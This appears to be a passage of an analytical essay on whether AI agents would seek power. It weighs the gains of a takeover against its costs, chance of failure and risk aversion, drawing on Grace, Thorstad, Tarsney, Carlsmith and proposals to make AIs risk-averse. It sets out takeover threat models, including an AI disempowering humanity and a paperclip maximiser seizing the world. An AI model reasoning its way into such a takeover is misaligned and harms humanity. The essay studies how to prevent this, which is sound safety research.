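| Rewards | Chance that a reward is below x | Would pay 0.1 | Would pay 0.25 | Would pay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
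| Scarce | x^(1/10) | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Uniform | x | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Plentiful | x^10 | 35% | 6% | 0.1% |

In all three rows, almost every goal favours power when gaining it requires giving up no reward. The last row also applies to uniform rewards if the alternative leads to ten end states instead of one, because the best of ten uniform draws is below x with probability x^10. So an agent that is easy to please and an agent with many alternatives to choose from are equally reluctant to give up reward for power.

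The curve levels off because no reward exceeds 1. If rewards were exponentially distributed, they would have no maximum. The best of 10^53 draws would then average about 123 times the mean reward, and power would be worth giving up 100 times the mean reward under nearly every goal. The curve also assumes that the options are independent. If most of them are near-copies, as in Dreamland, the curve for a much smaller n applies.

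Delay also makes power less worth seeking. Suppose the agent needs 100 steps to gain power and earns nothing in the meantime. With 10^53 uniform options at the end, it seeks power if γ^100 exceeds x, so it does so under a share γ^100 of goals. This share is 90% at a discount rate of 0.999 but only 37% at 0.99.

### Goals that power would help but not repay

Katja Grace makes a similar point about human goals in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She wants some good romance, and she thinks taking over the universe would help if she could do it for free, but it is so difficult and expensive that the idea isn't worth considering. Her goal favours power at c = 0, but it drops out of the count long before c reaches its real value.

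Grace calls it a "quantitative empirical question" whether taking over the universe is the best way to achieve a particular goal. She agrees that takeover is probably easier for an AI than for her, but asks whether it is so much easier that a laughably unhelpful strategy for her would always be the best one for an AI. She imagines superintelligent systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share, within broad legality, and never find that murdering everyone is the best way to do so.

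The human comparison is limited evidence because hardly anyone has ever had a realistic chance of taking over the world. The fact that people rarely try is therefore evidence of the difficulty and risk they face, but very weak evidence of how much they would gain. The comparison does show that a goal can benefit from power in principle without ever leading to an attempt to get it.

Grace also doubts that AI systems will care about the distant future. People rarely have goals for a hundred years ahead, so the economic incentive to train AI for very long-term goals may be limited. If she is right, the discount rate for a slow takeover could be closer to the waiting example's 0.99 than to its 0.999.

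### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents would pursue it. But catastrophe depends on how far they would go, so he formulates a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue certain values so far that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity. People differ in how far they would go. Thorstad wants to be paid every month, as most people do, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and very few seek control over all of humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

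We can restate his three claims in terms of gains and costs. Power helps a goal if the gain from it, before costs, is positive. An agent pursues some form of power if the gain from that form exceeds its cost. The agent pursues power to a catastrophic degree if the gain from disempowering humanity exceeds the whole cost of doing so, including whatever the agent loses because it cares about people.

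Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the third claim and that the theorems support only weaker ones. He seems right about the theorems that count goals. These theorems do establish pursuit, because a reward function in these models covers everything the agent cares about, and an optimal agent takes whichever action is best overall. Thorstad grants in the earlier version of his paper that some theorems establish pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. But a count at a price of zero doesn't tell us how many agents would still seek power at a higher price, and the case of plentiful rewards above shows that almost none might do so.

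Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. An agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, which helps explain why people couldn't easily stop it, but not why it would try in the first place. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad replies that wanting to keep options open may not lead to this, because disempowering people could also close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

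Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem does imply that an agent would take resources to a catastrophic degree, but only by assuming that the agent gains more from a region's resources than it could lose by taking them. Thorstad accepts that a premise about such trade-offs, if true, might establish the third claim, but says it would not do so through instrumental convergence.

Thorstad's wording may make the third claim sound harder to satisfy than it is. He writes that an agent would have to be "utterly unconcerned with the consequences" to accept the disempowerment of humanity in exchange for power. An agent that places no value on human control would accept this for a tiny gain, but even one that values human control considerably would accept it if the gain were large enough. Thorstad calls it "catastrophic underweighting" when the agent cares too little about disempowering people, and "rapid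 swamping" when it values something else so much that this outweighs its concern.

He doubts that AI systems will be misaligned to either degree. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. This shows that the model recognised the moral objection. It is weaker evidence of how much such a system would give up to respect that objection when it acts, and the cost in the third claim depends on how much it would give up.

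### Absolute power

Tarsney offers the strongest reason to expect a large gain. He admits that absolute power, which would give any agent its favourite outcome, is an idealisation. But expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. For example, if utilities run from 0 to 1 and an agent can bring about any outcome with probability 0.99, it can achieve an expected utility of at least 0.99.

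The gain is then close to 1 minus the value of what the agent would otherwise get. The same quantity set the limit of the gain curve, because an agent with enough independent options can get close to its ideal outcome. If the agent would otherwise get something close to its worst outcome, the gain is nearly the whole range of its utilities.

Tarsney lists the circumstances that would weaken this temptation. The agent's prospects without power might already be very good, or seeking power might have serious downsides. The world might also contain many strong agents, as it does now. No one could then hope for anything like absolute power, and those who sought power would take great risks and give up things like a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that in such a world, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do.

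Tarsney left open how likely a random agent is to seek power when it may well fail, but a simple case is easy to calculate. Suppose there are very many outcomes, with independent utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and success gives the agent its favourite. Suppose also that failure gives it the worst outcome and not trying gives it a single random outcome worth x. The agent then tries when its chance of success, q, exceeds x, so the share of goals that lead to an attempt is q. If failure instead gives a random outcome, the share rises to (1 + q)/2. If failure gives the worst outcome but the agent could otherwise choose the best of ten random outcomes, the share falls to q^10.

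| Chance of success | Failure is the worst outcome | Failure is a random outcome | Failure is the worst outcome, but the agent has ten alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 55% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.5% | 90% |

At even odds of success, the share ranges from 0.1% to 75% depending on what the agent has to lose. Tarsney considers even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking cause for worry. By that standard, the first two columns are worrying at even odds, and so is the result that, for 50% of goals, gaining 10^53 options is worth giving up half the reward range. But the differences in this table are far too large to dismiss as questions of precision. They also depend on assumptions about the agent's situation, which we may be able to check or change, as well as on the distribution over goals.

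Tarsney's model leaves out agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, as Thorstad thinks most people do. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents may still favour power on balance. We can add this to the gain curve. Suppose each agent adds a personal like or dislike of power, drawn uniformly from between −k and k and independent of its other values, to its gain. If k is at least 1, the share of goals that favour free power becomes

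1/2 + (average gain)/(2k).

With k = 1, the share for two options falls from 67% to 58%. For 10^53 options, where the average gain is 1/2, it falls from almost 100% to 75%. With k = 5, the two shares are 52% and 55%. Tarsney's conclusion still holds, but the majority shrinks as these feelings get stronger, and its size now depends on the average gain. The symmetry comes only from ignorance, so it no longer holds if developers can train agents to dislike seeking power.

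Even absolute power need not harm anyone. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza together. Everyone likes mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other suggestion. Each person can determine the toppings with certainty, so all have absolute power at once. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. How much an agent gains by taking power away from people therefore depends on how much they would have obstructed it.

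### When the price almost disappears

Carlsmith (2021) made one of the best-known cases for concern in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He argued that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power if they had problematic objectives. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he says that such agents will generally have these incentives "other things equal", which sets aside whatever they must give up to gain power.

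In a 2025 essay, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that his earlier work left the idea too vague, and that some incentive to seek power is not enough. We have to compare an AI's best plan for seizing power (its best "rogue" option) with its best alternative. He names four things that matter:

- Satisfaction: how good the AI finds its best alternative.
- Ambition: how much it values the power it would win.
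- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there.
- Failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing.

He doesn't turn this into a formula, and he doesn't assume that an AI strictly calculates expected values. For one that does, the simplest version is to seize power if

q × (value of success) + (1 − q) × (value of failure) − inhibition > satisfaction,

where q is the chance of success.

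Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would have to spend her life on the run. Suppose she values that life at 0.8, getting caught at 0.2 and her present life at 0.6, and her scruples about lying and stealing lower the value of trying by 0.1. She will steal only if her chance of success is above 83%, so she won't at the 50% in his example. If a better job raises the value of her present life to 0.75, she won't steal even if success is certain. She would still be happy to have the money if she could get it without stealing or going on the run.

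An employer can thus prevent the theft by changing the employee's options or her motives. Carlsmith thinks the debate about AI has focused too much on the extremes, where an AI either can be trusted with any amount of power or can't do any harm, whatever its motives. He expects it to remain useful to rely partly on an AI's motives and partly on limits to its options. People already discourage crime in both ways, by making it harder and by teaching children that it is wrong.

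He also explains why the price got so little attention in the older literature, which often assumed a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do, so any advantage in having taken over is reason enough to do it. On the gain curve, c is then close to zero, and the share of goals with a positive gain predicts behaviour fairly well.

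Even then, taking power can have substantial drawbacks for an AI. Carlsmith notes that it might dislike the result of a takeover. And if developers can reliably instil rules against lying, manipulation, hacking and taking over, these rules may together block most of the routes to power. But when the other drawbacks are close to zero, a small gain is enough to outweigh a weak dislike.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", though not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent could take over alone if AI capabilities advance very quickly. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to guard against a takeover. This is close to Tarsney's world of many strong agents, but it is safe only if those agents don't join the takeover. If several AIs can easily take over together, the risk of failure is low again, though each would probably have to share what it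 gained with others that have different goals.

### Goals that need little

How much an agent gains from more power also depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value to it. In the earlier comparison of budgets, an agent that wanted as many proofs as possible could use all the extra money, while one that wanted a single proof gained almost nothing from it.

Even a tiny gain can be enough to motivate a takeover that has no downside. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Carlsmith cites on this point, describes an AI that has to make a single paperclip but takes over the world to be more certain that it has succeeded. Suppose it is already 99.9% sure, and ruling the world would raise this to 99.9999%. The gain is about a thousandth of its utility range. If a failed attempt meant losing the paperclip, the AI would try only if the risk of failure were below about one in a thousand.

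*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AI systems so that resources such as money and compute have diminishing marginal utility for them. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to be misaligned, people could often pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a high chance of a modest payment to a lower chance of seizing everything. Forethought, which published the proposal, points out that this risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, so it is also compatible with the formulas used here.

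For comparison, Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI whose utility is proportional to its resources. If it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to ensure its cooperation. The table shows the same threshold for other utility functions, where r is the fraction of the universe that the AI controls. The last column uses r/(r + 0.001), so a thousandth of the universe gives the AI about half its maximum possible utility.

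| Chance of successful takeover | Utility r | Utility √r | Utility r/(r + 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 9% |

These figures assume that the AI trusts people to hand over what they offer. They also show how much the protection depends on the chance that a takeover fails. An AI in the last column would give up a 50% chance of everything for a thousandth of the universe, but it would want 9% of the universe to give up a 99% chance. If takeover were certain to succeed and had no other downside, none of the three would accept less than the whole universe, because each still prefers more to less. Only a goal that gains nothing from resources beyond some point would remove the incentive.

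The shape of the utility function also affects whether a gain can outweigh an agent's other values. Suppose an agent assigns a value of -1,000,000 to disempowering humanity and a value of 1 to every star it controls. It will disempower humanity if doing so gains it more than a million stars, and our galaxy has more than a hundred billion. If the total value it places on stars can never exceed 1,000, no number of stars will be enough. A similar limit applies to the easily satiated goals in Grace's footnote, so a modest loss can outweigh the gain.

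An agent that has achieved its goal may still want resources to defend it. If an agent wants only a single paperclip and a rival could destroy it, the agent has a reason to want an army, perhaps a larger one than the rival's. Even a goal that needs very little can therefore take more and more resources to protect. How much an agent gains from extra defences depends on how likely it thinks an attack is and whether it expects other agents to protect it.

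*Risk-Averse AIs* raises the worry that AI systems might reason their way out of risk aversion. Training creates another difficulty because, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) explains, developers can afford to train an AI only on low-stakes gambles, but its caution has to carry over to astronomically high stakes. The paper investigates this by making Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously when the stakes are low. Behaviour in training can't by itself show whether caution will carry over, because two utility functions can rank all gambles below a million dollars the same way and still assign completely different values to a galaxy.
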